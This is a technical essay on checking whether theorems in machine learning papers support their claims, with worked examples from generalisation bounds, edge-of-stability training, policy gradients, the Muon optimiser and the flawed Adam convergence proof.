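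Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, came closer to a theorem about the minima themselves. They related the error of a simplified network to a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. In that model, the lowest critical points lie in a band that starts at the global minimum, and minima outside the band become exponentially rare as the network grows. The connection requires three assumptions, including that certain variables are independent. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call the assumptions "very strong". The claims that matter most to practitioners are that training ends in the band and that the minima there do well on test data, and Choromanska and colleagues explicitly labelled these as conjecture. According to *Random matrix theory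 and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links between networks and spin glasses and instead uses similar objects as a simple setting for studying training.

The belief has held up better than the argument for it, because evidence from training networks supports it. Large networks routinely reach almost zero training error, so poor local minima cannot be what limits them.

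Authors stretch the no free lunch theorem in a similar way. The classical form that Bastounis and colleagues cite states that every learning algorithm fails on some classification problem. A toy version of the spam filter shows why. Suppose emails differ in only three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of email, and the filter has seen the correct labels for five of them. The other three kinds could be labelled in eight ways. Any set of guesses for those three gets an average of 1.5 right across the eight labellings, no better than tossing a coin.

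That average gives equal weight to every labelling, and most labellings have no pattern. Developers face one world, in which similar emails usually deserve similar labels. Guarantees are also still possible, since Hoeffding's inequality holds for every labelling. Citing the theorem to support a heuristic gives no reason to expect it to succeed on the paper's problem.

### The guarantee is too weak

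A theorem can be about the right quantity and still be useless. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its true error, and a generalisation bound is a limit on that gap.

The simplest such bound extends the argument about developers who try many filters. If a model takes k bits to write down, there are 2ᵏ possible models of that length. Adding up Hoeffding's limit for each of them, given n training examples, and setting the total to 5% gives

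gap ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

The number of bits is proportional to the number of parameters p, so the bound grows as √(p/n). With 10 million parameters and 50,000 examples, √(p/n) is √200, or about 14. The theorem would guarantee that the true error rate is at most 1,400 percentage points above the training error, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing √(p/n) to 0.1 would take a billion examples.

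Counting the possible models more cleverly does not solve the problem, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. It fitted the training images perfectly and got 85.75% of the test images right. When they trained the same network with the same settings on the same images with random labels, it again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing.

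The gap was about 14 percentage points in one case and 90 in the other. A bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples is the same in both cases, so it cannot be lower than 0.90. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network able to represent only a narrow range of patterns would have failed to fit the random labels, so its high true error would have shown up in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the experiment does not rule out generalisation by deep networks, but does imply that an informative bound must use something more than the design, such as the size of the trained weights or the structure of the data.

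Researchers then derived many bounds that depend on the trained weights, for example on how far training moved them from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set out five things such a bound should do:

- be small enough to exclude something
- apply to the network as trained, without modification
- vary with the network's width and depth as the real gap does
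- rise as the share of random labels rises
- shrink with more data as fast as the real gap does

No bound they knew of met all five requirements. They tested the last one on a five-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds would rise by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. The bounds were better when training processed more examples at each step, so the effect depends partly on the training settings.

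Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that the problem can lie in uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds, which limits the gap for every model in a set at once. In their examples, the bound is nearly vacuous even when the set contains only the accurate models that training produces. For almost any dataset, the set contains a model that gets that dataset wrong but does well on nearly all other data. The bound has to allow for that model, although training on that dataset would never produce it. The proof applies to particular simple models, and it doesn't rule out useful bounds when training explicitly penalises large weights.

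### Bounds that do exclude something

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network in 2017 using PAC-Bayes. The bound includes a penalty for how far the model departs from a choice made before anyone looked at the data, so the penalty can be small even when the model has many parameters. In one version, the penalty depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model after compression, as in the formula above.

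Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that these bounds mostly apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network, which could behave differently from the original. They propose a bound for the unmodified network and report useful values for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled images. For a network with a measured error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3.

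The random-label experiment is a quick test of this bound. Than and Phan divide the possible inputs into regions and bound the true error by the training error plus terms that depend only on how many training examples fall in each region, so these terms are the same for true and random labels. With 200 equally filled regions and 90% confidence, they add up to about 0.24 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that fitted 95.2% of randomly assigned ImageNet labels, so the bound on its error would be about 0.29. Its true error is 99.9%, because the labels are random and there are 1,000 categories. The theorem therefore cannot be correct as stated for a network trained on the same examples used to compute the bound, and the 30 reported values are not guaranteed limits on true error.

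A sounder recent result concerns language models that judge whether another AI system's output is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) froze existing judges and trained a tiny adaptor on new safety data. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, their smallest adaptor takes only 80 bits to describe. A standard, widely used LoRA adaptor took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, a safety dataset with about 300,000 examples. Putting these numbers into the simple formula shows why the number of bits matters.

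| What the bits describe | Bits | Examples | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 10 million parameters at 32 bits each | 320 million | 50,000 | 47 |
| Smallest standard LoRA adaptor | 800,000 | 300,567 | 0.96 |
| 80-bit adaptor | 80 | 300,567 | 0.01 |
| 80-bit adaptor, small dataset | 80 | 792 | 0.19 |

(√(p/n) would give 14 instead of 47 for the first figure because it ignores the 32 bits that each parameter takes.) Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, with the same pattern of results. On BeaverTails, their bounds guaranteed error rates of at most 0.169 to 0.226 for the compact adaptors, depending on the judge, but were vacuous for standard LoRA in every case. The compact adaptors' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. The objection about modified networks doesn't apply if the developers deploy the compressed judge itself.

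These bounds support the claim that a particular judge's error rate is below a stated level, provided that future cases come from the same source as the data. They explain much less about why deep networks generalise. Nearly all of the judge's ability comes from the frozen model, whose billions of parameters add nothing to the count because developers fixed them before using the safety data. The bound explains why a small adjustment to a capable model should carry over to new cases, but not how the original training produced a capable model or why such a small adjustment was enough.

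If the claim is only about the error rate, a plain test on fresh data is often as good. Lamb and colleagues compared their bounds with ones based on examples held out from training. On the two smallest datasets, holding out about 10% of the data was enough to give a tighter guarantee, and on BeaverTails the two approaches stayed within 0.03 of each other. They defend PAC-Bayes on the grounds that it lets developers train on all of their scarce data and connects the guarantee to the adaptor's complexity. A held-out test gives the same guarantee to a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit one if they make the same number of mistakes.

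## Compare the assumptions with the method as run

Even when a theorem is about the right quantity, it supports a paper's claim only if its assumptions hold, at least roughly, for the method that produced the results. A reader can check this with a table that has a row for each assumption and columns for the assumption, what the code does, whether anyone can measure the assumption, and what happens to the conclusion if it fails.

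The first column takes some care, because assumptions appear in several places. The numbered ones are easy to find. Others look like settings in the theorem's statement, such as a step size that depends on the length of the run. Others are implicit in the pseudocode, which may leave out components that the experiments used. The second column comes from the paper's code or, if that isn't available, its list of settings.

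### The usual assumptions in optimisation theory

Most convergence theorems concern gradient descent or a variant of it. The loss is the model's error on its training data, as a function of its parameters. The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and its length is how steeply the loss rises in that direction. At each step, gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction, by the gradient's length times the learning rate η (also called the step size).

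A network with two weights is enough to show what theorists usually assume about the loss. It multiplies its input by u and then by v, and it should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is f(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

If a loss is convex, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Even the two-weight network's loss is not convex, because it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, (0, 0). The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent started there would never move.

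Smoothness means that the gradients at any two points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the points, so L limits the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Theorists need this limit because each step uses only the slope at its starting point. With it, they can prove that a step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − Lη/2) times the squared length of the gradient, and this amount is positive when η is below 2/L. The loss cannot fall by more than its starting height above the minimum, so the average squared gradient over T steps is at most a constant divided by T. Without convexity, this shows only that training reaches points where the gradient is close to zero. In the two-weight network, the curvature in the direction of u is v², so no single L covers every setting of the weights.

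Bounded gradients means that the gradient's length never exceeds some limit, so no single step can move the parameters far. In the example, the gradient's u component is 90 at (1, 10), and it grows without limit as v increases. Many theorems instead need only a limit on noise, the random error from using a small batch of examples at each step rather than all the data.

Small steps keep η below the limit set by the curvature. When there is noise, theorists usually also shrink the steps over time or use smaller steps for longer planned runs, because steps of constant size keep responding to the noise.

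| Assumption | What a typical training run does | Can anyone measure it? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Trains a neural network, whose loss is not convex | No need, since it is known to be false | Training may stop on flat ground far above the minimum |
| Smoothness | Nothing holds the curvature below a fixed ceiling | Yes, along the path that training takes | A step can raise the loss |
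| Bounded gradients | Sometimes enforces a limit by shortening long gradients | Yes, by recording their lengths | One step can move the parameters a long way |
| Small or shrinking steps | Uses steps chosen by trial and error | Yes, from the settings | The parameters may never settle |

A theorist can reasonably reply that these conditions need to hold only for the weights that training reaches. The two-weight network causes trouble mainly when its weights are large, and training might never make them large. But someone then has to test whether the conditions hold during training. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured, during training, the quantities that such proofs have to control. None of the assumptions they tested, including modern ones based on limits on curvature, reliably captured optimisation performance. They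 also observed that theorists often choose assumptions partly because they seem intuitive and partly because they make the analysis easier.

### Curvature rises to meet the step size

The limit of 2/L is easiest to see on a one-dimensional bowl, ½ax², whose curvature is a everywhere. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If a is 20 and η is 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, and x swings from side to side as it approaches the minimum. If η is 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and the swings grow with each step.

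Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature of the loss while training networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. This is the simplest case for the theory because it has no noise. They trained a small network on 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit on curvature is 2/0.01 = 200. When the curvature reached 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the loss kept falling, unevenly, while the curvature hovered at or just above 200.

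In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through. The curvature immediately began to rise again and stopped rising only when training was back at the limit. They found the same behaviour across many network designs, including a transformer trained on text.

The standard theorem assumes that L is a fixed property of the problem and requires a step size below 2/L. In these experiments, the step size determined the curvature instead. The guaranteed decrease, η(1 − Lη/2), is zero when η equals 2/L, so the theorem guarantees nothing under the conditions in which the networks trained. Restricting the assumption to the path of training does not help, because the researchers measured the curvature along that path.

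A user could satisfy the assumption by taking much smaller steps. For a standard image classifier, Cohen and colleagues calculated that the step size would have to stay below about 0.0009, and training would then take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network trained in 329 steps. The theorem therefore covers a version of the method that needs at least 50 times as many steps as the one people would use.

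In ordinary training on random batches, the curvature does not settle at a value that anyone can predict from the settings, although larger steps and smaller batches do keep it lower. The curvature also rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. For ordinary training, the entry for smoothness should therefore be "unknown" until somebody measures it.

In the two-weight network, training near (10, 0.1) doesn't diverge because its swings carry it to a flatter minimum where it can settle. At any minimum, the largest curvature is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.021, training can settle only where this curvature is below about 95, so it cannot settle at (10, 0.1). Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where η is the step size and r = uv − 1 is the current error. Because r is squared, errors of either sign make the weights more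 equal, and minima with more equal weights have lower curvature.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, extended this idea to networks in general. Suppose the parameters have swung a distance x from the centre of their path, along the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient there is approximately the sum of three terms:

- the gradient at the centre
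- a term proportional to x, which changes sign with each swing and averages to zero
- ½x² times the gradient of the curvature itself, which does not average to zero

The usual analysis stops at the second term and so predicts only growing swings. Because of the third, training at the limit descends on the curvature as well as on the loss. The averaged path follows a differential equation that they call a central flow. When a single direction is at the limit, it is

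dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²(t)∇S(w)]

where w stands for the parameters, S is the largest curvature, ∇ means "gradient of" and σ² is the average squared swing. They chose σ² to be the one value that holds S at 2/η.

This derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. The evidence for it is experimental. In an experiment with an image-recognition network, the central flow stayed close to the real parameters over thousands of steps and predicted the size of the swings. The standard continuous approximation, which ignores the swings, drifted steadily away from the real parameters.

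### The missing discount in policy gradients

The assumptions can also differ from the method in the update formula, where a reader can find the gap without running anything. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers often say they maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of rewards with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number just below 1.

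The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of this return. It is the expected value, over the agent's behaviour, of

Σ γᵗ · ψ(sₜ, aₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ)

where ψ is the change in parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ, and Q is the discounted reward to expect from then on. The discount therefore enters twice, once inside Q and once as the outer factor γᵗ. Many popular methods keep it inside Q and drop the outer factor. With a discount of 0.99, a decision at step 100 should have a weight of 0.37, and these methods give it a weight of 1. At step 500 the correct weight is 0.007.

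A plausible practical reason to drop the factor is that an agent using it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long task, though in most real tasks the later part matters more than that. But the resulting update is no longer the gradient in the theorem. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that, in general, it is not the gradient of any other objective either.

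Their example has two decisions. The agent first continues with probability p, which depends on a parameter θ₁, and then collects a reward of 1 with probability q, which depends on θ₂. The expected discounted return is γpq. If p′ and q′ are the derivatives of p and q with respect to their parameters, the gradient is (γp′q, γpq′). Without the outer discount, the second component loses its γ because the second decision happens at step 1, and the update becomes (γp′q, pq′).

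On any smooth landscape, the rate at which the eastward slope changes as you go north equals the rate at which the northward slope changes as you go east. Here those rates are γp′q′ and p′q′, which differ whenever γ is less than 1, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth function.

This is not always harmful. In the two-decision example, both components still have the right sign, so the update raises the return. But Nota and Thomas also built an example in which a single parameter controls the choice in every situation and the discount is 0. There, the update drives the agent towards a total reward of −99, the worst possible, when the opposite choice would earn +99. They state that similar examples exist in long tasks with discounts of 0.99 or higher.

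To see whether researchers knew about the difference, they reviewed the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight algorithms leave out the outer factor, and only one of the papers points this out. The A3C and ACKTR papers make false statements about the gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also reports that people have often mistaken the approximation for the true gradient.

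A second gap is in the proofs that policy gradient methods converge. According to *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, these proofs assume a limit on how sharply the policy changes with its parameters, and standard neural networks rarely satisfy that assumption.

In October 2026 Nota and Thomas revised their paper and narrowed its scope. The proof covers the plain update, computed from the agent's current behaviour. Several of the eight algorithms also reuse old data, rescale the update or reward randomness, so the proof does not show that those complete algorithms lack an objective. Experiments are good evidence that methods without the outer factor work well in practice, but the policy gradient theorem does not show that these methods follow the gradient of the discounted return. Nota and Thomas call the reason they work well an open question.

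### Filling in the table for Muon

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, has become a leading way to train large language models. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and those amounts are its singular values. Muon keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and pushes the singular values of this average towards 1 before each update, so the update has roughly the same strength in every direction.

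Computing this exactly is expensive. The usual code scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1 and then applies a polynomial five times, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Large singular values end up between roughly 0.7 and 1.2. Tiny ones grow about 485-fold in total, so a value of 0.00001 becomes only about 0.005.

Early theory mostly left this approximation out. In *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the exact calculation for a single matrix and said that practical versions approximate it. The difference may matter, because *HTMuon* (2026) reports that the five-step version performs better in practice than the exact one. *Beyond the Ideal* (2025) added the approximation error to the theory as an explicit assumption.

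Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Practical Muon*, went further and analysed the actual polynomial, along with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Their theorem bounds the average length of the gradient over T steps by a constant times T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. This is the table for their theorem.

| Assumption | What the code does | Can anyone measure it? | If it fails |
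|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps of the usual polynomial | The same | Yes, from the code | Holds by design |
| The loss has a lower limit | Standard losses are never negative | Known in advance | Holds by design |
| Batch gradients are right on average, with limited noise | Draws batches at random | Partly, by sampling at points along the path | The noise terms in the bound may have no limit |
| Smoothness, with one L everywhere | Nothing enforces it | Only along the path | Muon may not converge |
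| Step size in proportion to T^(−3/4), and 1 − β to T^(−1/2), where β is the momentum setting | Typically keeps β fixed, however long the run | Yes, from the settings | Part of the bound stops shrinking |
| Very weak weight decay | Uses a value chosen for good results | Yes, from the settings | The proof no longer shows progress at each step |
| One weight matrix | Trains many matrices together, and other parameters with a second optimiser | Yes, from the code | The theorem does not cover the whole model |

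Wang and colleagues justify smoothness and limited noise by calling them standard and citing earlier work, neither of which shows that they hold. *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (2026) shows that the conclusion depends on smoothness, because Muon can fail to converge on a loss with kinks even if the loss is convex and has bounded gradients. Many neural networks also have kinks, because they use units whose output changes slope abruptly. The same paper proposes a modified Muon that converges in this setting, but the modified version did not work better in practice.

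Wang and colleagues point out that small step sizes and a momentum β close to 1 are common in such analyses. Every run satisfies their momentum formula, since any β equals 1 − c/√T for some constant c. But if 1 − β stays at 0.05, a common choice, the noise term in their bound stays constant as runs get longer, so a longer run is no longer guaranteed to lower the bound. For a matrix whose smaller side is 256, their constants make that term about 18 times the noise in a batch gradient.

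Other work suggests that the problem lies in the method as well as the proof. *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (Li and Tan, 2026) shows that with a fixed learning rate and momentum, persistent noise can prevent Muon from converging. Without a small stabilising constant in the scaling step, Muon can cycle on a smooth convex function even when there is no noise. The size of its update hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so near a minimum it can step over the bottom and back. With a single weight, a minimum at 0 and updates of size 0.1, it could alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 for ever.

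The defence of weight decay is less convincing. Wang and colleagues argue that their condition allows a useful amount, because the coefficient λ can be of order T^(−1/4), or about 0.05 for a published run of 176,000 steps. Their argument leaves out the constants. The proof requires η times λ to be at most C₂/(2C₃T), where C₂ is about 0.70 and C₃ is about 19 for a matrix whose smaller side is 256. Weight decay alone would then shrink the weights by less than 2% over the whole run, so the theorem includes weight decay only in an amount too small to do much. With a step size of 0.0002 and a λ of 0.1, weight decay alone would shrink them by 97% over 176,000 steps.

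The constants also weaken the claim that the bound does not depend on the size of the matrix. C₃ grows with the square root of the matrix's smaller side, as earlier bounds did, until that side reaches about 160,000, far wider than the layers of published language models. It then levels off at about 485.

Wang and colleagues tested the conclusion directly on an image classifier with 118 million parameters, where the gradient shrank at a rate broadly resembling T^(−1/4). They did not test it on large language models because computing the full gradient there is impractical.

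*Convergence of Practical Muon with Finite Newton–Schulz Iterations and Nesterov Momentum* (Peng, Wang and Yu, 2026) covers a different part of the method. It analyses many matrices that train together but leaves out weight decay. Both papers describe their subject as "practical Muon", but neither covers the whole method.

### Stated, measured and hidden gaps

Authors state a gap when they tell the reader that the theorem and the method differ. Peng and colleagues do this well, saying that they leave out weight decay, the second optimiser and the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, and that their bound does not vanish with fixed momentum. They also warn that the bound, which does not otherwise depend on matrix size, can depend on it when updates are rescaled by that size. This matters in practice because PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers several such rescalings in its version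 of Muon. Stating a gap saves readers from having to find it, but they still don't know how much the difference matters.

*Phases of Muon* (2026) measures the gap between an assumption in its proofs and the method as run. Its sharpest results assume that the singular values are equalised exactly, whereas the method uses a five-step approximation. The paper compares this approximation with exact alternatives on the same momentum matrices. The approximation behaves like the exact calculation, with a small difference because it only partly amplifies the smallest singular values.

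*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) tests an assumption that the curvature has a simple structure. For each of four weight matrices with 65,536 entries, the researchers computed the curvature for every pair of weights, more than four billion numbers per matrix, and found that a simple approximation left only small errors. This is strong evidence for one small model at the end of its training, but they didn't test larger models or earlier stages. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the gap concerning the exact calculation in one sentence. They examined a second gap by tracking the curvature condition under which Muon should beat gradient descent while training two small networks, and the condition held at the steps they tested.

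A gap is hidden when a reader can find it only by comparing the theorem with the method. The missing discount was hidden in most of the papers that Nota and Thomas reviewed, though not necessarily on purpose, since the writers may not have noticed it themselves. The strength of weight decay in the Muon theorem is partly hidden, because the paper gives the formula without stating its consequence.

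Putting a paper's own settings into the theorem's formulas is a good way to find such gaps. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) did this with a formula for the best constant learning rate, taken from an earlier theory of training noise. For two neural networks, the formula gave about 4, but a practitioner would use about 0.1. The researchers then examined which of the theory's assumptions had failed.

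## Check the proof

A theorem can be about the right quantity and make only assumptions that hold for the method, and still be false because one step of its proof does not follow. Few readers check proofs line by line. The best-documented case in machine learning is the convergence theorem for the optimiser Adam, published in 2014, which three researchers at Google refuted in 2018.

### The theorem behind Adam

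Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. One of them, m, follows recent gradients, and the other, v, follows their squares. If g is the current gradient, then

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and the parameter moves by −α·m/√v, where α is the step size. (The full method also adds a tiny constant to √v and corrects both averages early in training.) Dividing by √v gives a parameter with small gradients steps about as large as one with big gradients. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, recommended β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so v reflects roughly the last thousand steps.

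Kingma and Ba's theorem is about online learning, in which convex loss functions arrive one at a time and the learner must choose its parameters before seeing each one. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters, chosen in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's regret over T steps grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. They assumed that gradients are bounded, the parameters stay within a bounded region, and α and β₁ shrink over time.

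The proof bounds the regret by a sum that includes, for each step t, the term

(θₜ − θ*)² · (√vₜ/αₜ − √vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁)

where θₜ is the parameter's current value and θ* is its best value. Kingma and Ba replaced each squared distance by the largest value it could take. The remaining differences then cancel in pairs, leaving one manageable number.

The replacement is valid only if the second bracket is never negative. Suppose the bracket is −5 and the squared distance is 1, so the true term is −5. Replacing 1 with a maximum of 4 lowers the term to −20, so the sum is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit. For gradient descent with shrinking steps, the bracket is always positive because it doesn't include v and 1/α only grows. In Adam, v can fall faster than 1/α rises, which makes the bracket negative.

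### A counterexample with one parameter

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first published in 2018) gives a problem in which this happens. It has one parameter, x, restricted to values between −1 and 1. The losses are straight lines whose slopes repeat in the pattern C, −1, −1. If C is 3, each cycle of three losses adds up to x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

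Their proof sets β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. After a few rounds v settles into a cycle. The table gives the movement towards the best point at each step, in multiples of the step size, for Adam and for AMSGrad, the repaired method they proposed in the same paper.

| Slope | v | Adam's movement | AMSGrad's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | +1.05 | +1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | −0.76 | −0.35 |
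| −1 | 1.07 | −0.97 | −0.35 |
| Total | | −0.68 | +0.35 |

The large slope points in the right direction, but it also increases v at the same step, so Adam divides it by a large number. v has mostly decayed by the time Adam reaches the small slopes, so it takes nearly full steps in the wrong direction. The parameter drifts to +1, the worst point. The loss there exceeds the loss at the best point by at least 2C − 4 in every cycle, which is 2 when C is 3, so the average regret never falls below 2/3.

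Kingma and Ba assumed that √v divided by the step size never decreases. With steps that shrink as α/√t, it falls from about 28.6/α at step 100, right after a large slope, to about 13.2/α at step 101.

The example satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the theorem was wrong as well as its proof. But a β₂ of 0.1 is far from normal use, so Reddi and colleagues also ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on a problem whose slope is 1010 once in every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. Adam again went to +1, where the average loss is about 0.2 per step higher than at −1. That is a small difference for a problem whose loss on a single step can reach 1010. They also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, which covers the recommended settings, there is a problem on which Adam fails.

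### The repair needed a repair

AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current one. The bracket in the proof then cannot be negative, and in the table the parameter moves the right way. But a single unusually large gradient reduces a parameter's steps for the rest of training.

Reddi and colleagues' proof of a regret bound for AMSGrad also had a gap. They replaced the factor 1/(1 − β₁,ₜ), where β₁,ₜ is the value of β₁ at step t, with 1/(1 − β₁), which is at least as large because β₁,ₜ never exceeds its starting value. But the factor multiplies the reduction in squared distance to the best point, which is negative whenever a step moves away, and a larger factor then makes the product smaller. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, showed that this reduction can be negative by working out two steps of AMSGrad on the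 1010 problem. The first step reduced the squared distance by about 0.0013 and the second increased it by about 0.0009.

They found the same oversight in the original Adam proof and in three other papers. They posted their article on 7 April 2019, and Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof twelve days later. The conclusion still held, but at β₁ = 0.9 the coefficient on one term of the bound rose from 5 to 100.

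Both proofs replace a factor with its maximum without checking the sign of what the factor multiplies. A reader without much mathematics can look for such replacements, and can often test one as Tran and Le did, by running the method for two or three steps with actual numbers.

The corrected theorem still doesn't cover AMSGrad as people use it. It assumes β₁ shrinks over time, but users keep β₁ fixed. With a fixed β₁, one term in the bound grows as T to the power 1.5. The worst possible regret grows only in proportion to T, so the bound is vacuous. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that a later proof removed this requirement for β₁ below √β₂.

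### When Adam converges

Reddi and colleagues (2018) choose Adam's settings, β₁ and β₂, then design a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings. Someone training a model starts with a problem and can adjust the settings. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that the 2018 construction needs a different problem for each pair of settings. For a fixed problem, there are values of β₁ and β₂ for which Adam converges. Reddi and colleagues had worried that tuning to the problem would typically require separate settings for every parameter, but a follow-up, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), states that it does not.

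*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) notes that two other simple remedies, shrinking Adam's steps and presenting the losses in random order, fail on the 2018 example.

The 2018 theorem did not cover settings where β₁ is at least √β₂. In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty closed that gap by proving that every fixed pair of settings fails on some problem with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small positive number. The result extends to several relatives of Adam and to Muon. For the recommended settings, the formulas in their proof require δ to be below about 0.00005. Adam then still ends at the wrong point, but its average regret is at most about 0.000035 per step, on losses of size 1 or 2. The average loss is nearly flat in this case, so it hardly matters where the parameter ends up.

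Heilman and Mohanty also found a gap in a 2026 proof that Adam can diverge whatever its settings. One step seems to require β₁ < √(1 − β₂). At β₂ = 0.999 that limit is about 0.03, so the proof as written would not cover the recommended β₁ of 0.9. They suggested a modified example that should restore the result.

### What the error changed

The error changed very little about how people train models. The paper that introduced Adam has nearly 250,000 citations, and Heilman and Mohanty judge that Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. They list the published settings for the language models BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which all used Adam or its variant AdamW with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ of 0.95 or 0.999. Under the 2018 theorem, each of these settings fails on some problem.

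Kingma and Ba wrote that their analysis did not apply to non-convex problems, and they supported using Adam on neural networks with experiments instead. The theorem was decorative relative to the claim that Adam trains neural networks well, so its failure did not weaken the evidence for that claim.

Adam's regret bound would have been of little use for real runs even if it had been true. One term contains the factor 1/(1 − λ)², where λ sets how slowly β₁ shrinks. The paper suggests 1 − 10⁻⁸ as a typical value for λ, which makes the factor 10¹⁶. With the recommended settings and parameter vectors that stay within a distance of 1 from each other, that term alone exceeds the worst possible regret for any run shorter than about 10¹⁸ steps.

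The experiments did not expose the mistake either. Kingma and Ba trained logistic regression, a convex model, with the shrinking step sizes that the theorem assumes. Adam did well, and they concluded that the experiments "confirm the analysis on the rate of convergence in convex problems". But good results on a few ordinary problems cannot confirm a statement about all convex problems, and the counterexamples are unusual.

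The theorem did the most harm to researchers who built on it. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) restates the result as proved by Kingma and Ba. *Adam Accumulation to Reduce Memory Footprints of both Activations and Gradients* (2023) uses the original proof method to claim the same √T bound for a memory-saving variant, five years after the counterexample. Its readers gain nothing from that theorem, though experiments can still settle whether the variant saves memory.

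### How often proofs are wrong

Adam's proof received unusual scrutiny because so many people use the method. To find out how common mistakes are in ordinary papers, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, and described it in *To Err Is Human* (2025). One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and invalid derivations, and another tried to filter out false alarms. They ran the checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR.

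The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and 54% of them were in mathematics or formulas. That category includes typos in equations, so it is not a count of broken proofs. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change results or mislead a typical reader, in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. The share at NeurIPS rose between 2021 and 2025, even when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

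To measure false alarms, the researchers themselves examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They chose the 60 papers from those that already had a potentially substantive flag, so the rate may be lower in other papers. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker had rated 76 as substantive and the researchers rated 86, with only 62 in common. To measure misses, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% overall and 67% of the mathematical ones.

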